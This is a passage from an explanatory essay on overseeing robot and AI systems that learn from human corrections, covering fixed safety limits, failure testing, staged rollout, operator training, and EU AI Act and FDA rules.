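The company now has a new version, trained on corrections that may be late, clumsy or missing. Some safety limits should sit outside the learned policy, where feedback cannot loosen them. For example, a separate controller could stop the arm whenever it presses too hard or a person comes too close. If operators often take over because the robots are slow, the policy may learn to move faster, but the controller will still stop the arm at the same force. Engineers should be able to change the limit only through a separate safety review.

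A fixed limit causes some needless stops, and people will press the company to relax it. The company should count how often the limit is triggered. A new version that triggers it more often has probably got worse, even if nothing has broken.

#### Tests on old failures

The engineers then test the new version in the situations where earlier versions failed. They should keep some of these situations out of the training data, since a policy could otherwise pass by memorising them. Waymo's disputed school bus update shows why such tests matter.

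Tests on old failures can't reveal a new kind of failure, and passing a few tests proves little about rare failures. If a robot fails with probability $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent attempts without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the company needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. It can run most of these in simulation, but only for failures that the simulator reproduces well.

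#### Staged release and rollback

The company can first run the new policy in the background, where it proposes actions while the old policy controls the robot. This is safe and cheap, but it has the same weakness as behavioural cloning. The new policy encounters only the situations that the old one gets into, so engineers can't see where the new policy's mistakes would lead.

The new version then needs a trial on a few robots. Suppose the old version fails in 1% of boxes and the new one, unknown to the company, in 3%. In a trial of 500 boxes, the new version will fail about 15 times instead of five. If operators notice a third of the failures, they will intervene about five times instead of two, a difference the company could easily attribute to chance. Operators may also watch a new version more closely than the old one, which would distort the comparison. The company should therefore inspect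 every box in the trial, which takes one person about a day.

Before the trial starts, the company should decide which results would end it and who can order the return to the old version. Otherwise, people who have spent a month on an update will be tempted to explain away a bad result, much as OpenAI discounted testers' unease about its GPT-4o update. Corrections from a withdrawn version are still worth keeping if the log records which version the operator was correcting.

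#### Telling the operators

Even a better version of a system can cause accidents if it behaves differently from the version operators have learned to trust. A packer who knows that her robot always pauses before lifting glass will rely on that pause to check its grip. If the new version grips glass well and no longer pauses, she can no longer check the few grips it gets wrong.

Operators need to know which behaviour has changed, where the new version still fails and what it has stopped doing. A 2013 plane crash shows what can happen when people are wrong about what the automation is doing. An Asiana Airlines aircraft struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The NRC recounts that the pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling their speed, but it was in a mode that did not, so neither they nor the autothrottle was controlling it. Investigators found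 that the system's complexity and inadequate training had contributed to the crash.

A written notice probably won't be enough, since many of the Volvo drivers crashed despite explicit warnings. Experiencing a failure seems to work better, so the company could have each operator supervise the new version in a short session that includes some of its known failures. It could then plant faults over the following weeks to check whether the operator's attention had adjusted.

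If a robot's policy changed after every few attempts, as it did in Gu and colleagues' system, no operator could read a notice or practise after each change. Rapid updates may be reasonable in a laboratory or for small changes that can do little harm. Where a failure could injure someone, it seems better to keep the policy fixed for at least a whole shift, even if the robots learn more slowly.

### What regulators require

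Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

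These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

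Article 15 of the Act also addresses the learning loop. It requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. But neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires anyone to test operators with planted faults. A provider could supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without knowing how many failures operators catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for paying little attention to whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

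When a manufacturer applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device that uses AI, it can include a predetermined change control plan for updates. The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test and release the changes, and inform users. The third assesses the changes' benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan may still need one.

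Congress provided the legal basis for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on using them for AI in December 2024. Manufacturers don't have to submit a plan, but those that want to update a device without a new application have to follow one. The EU Act similarly doesn't count a change as a substantial modification if the provider specified it during the original assessment.

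The FDA's approach is useful for a system that learns from corrections because the manufacturer must choose its tests before it sees the new version's results. But it still depends on the data. If a plan allowed retraining on doctors' overrides without measuring how often doctors missed errors, a manufacturer could follow the plan exactly and still train the device to repeat errors that the doctors missed.

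In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a controversial algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and that person can then take the blame for errors that come from the agency's choice or the vendor's product.

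The evidence on bail judges supports the first part of his argument. The hotline staff in Allegheny County are a partial counterexample, but they could check the original records, and a policy that only requires a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that access.

Green would require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit this case to public review. Planted faults and reviews of uneventful cases could supply some of the evidence about oversight, but they would be less useful for showing that the algorithm is appropriate. Even if a judge caught every wrong risk score, people could reasonably disagree about whether a court should use such scores to decide who waits for trial in jail.
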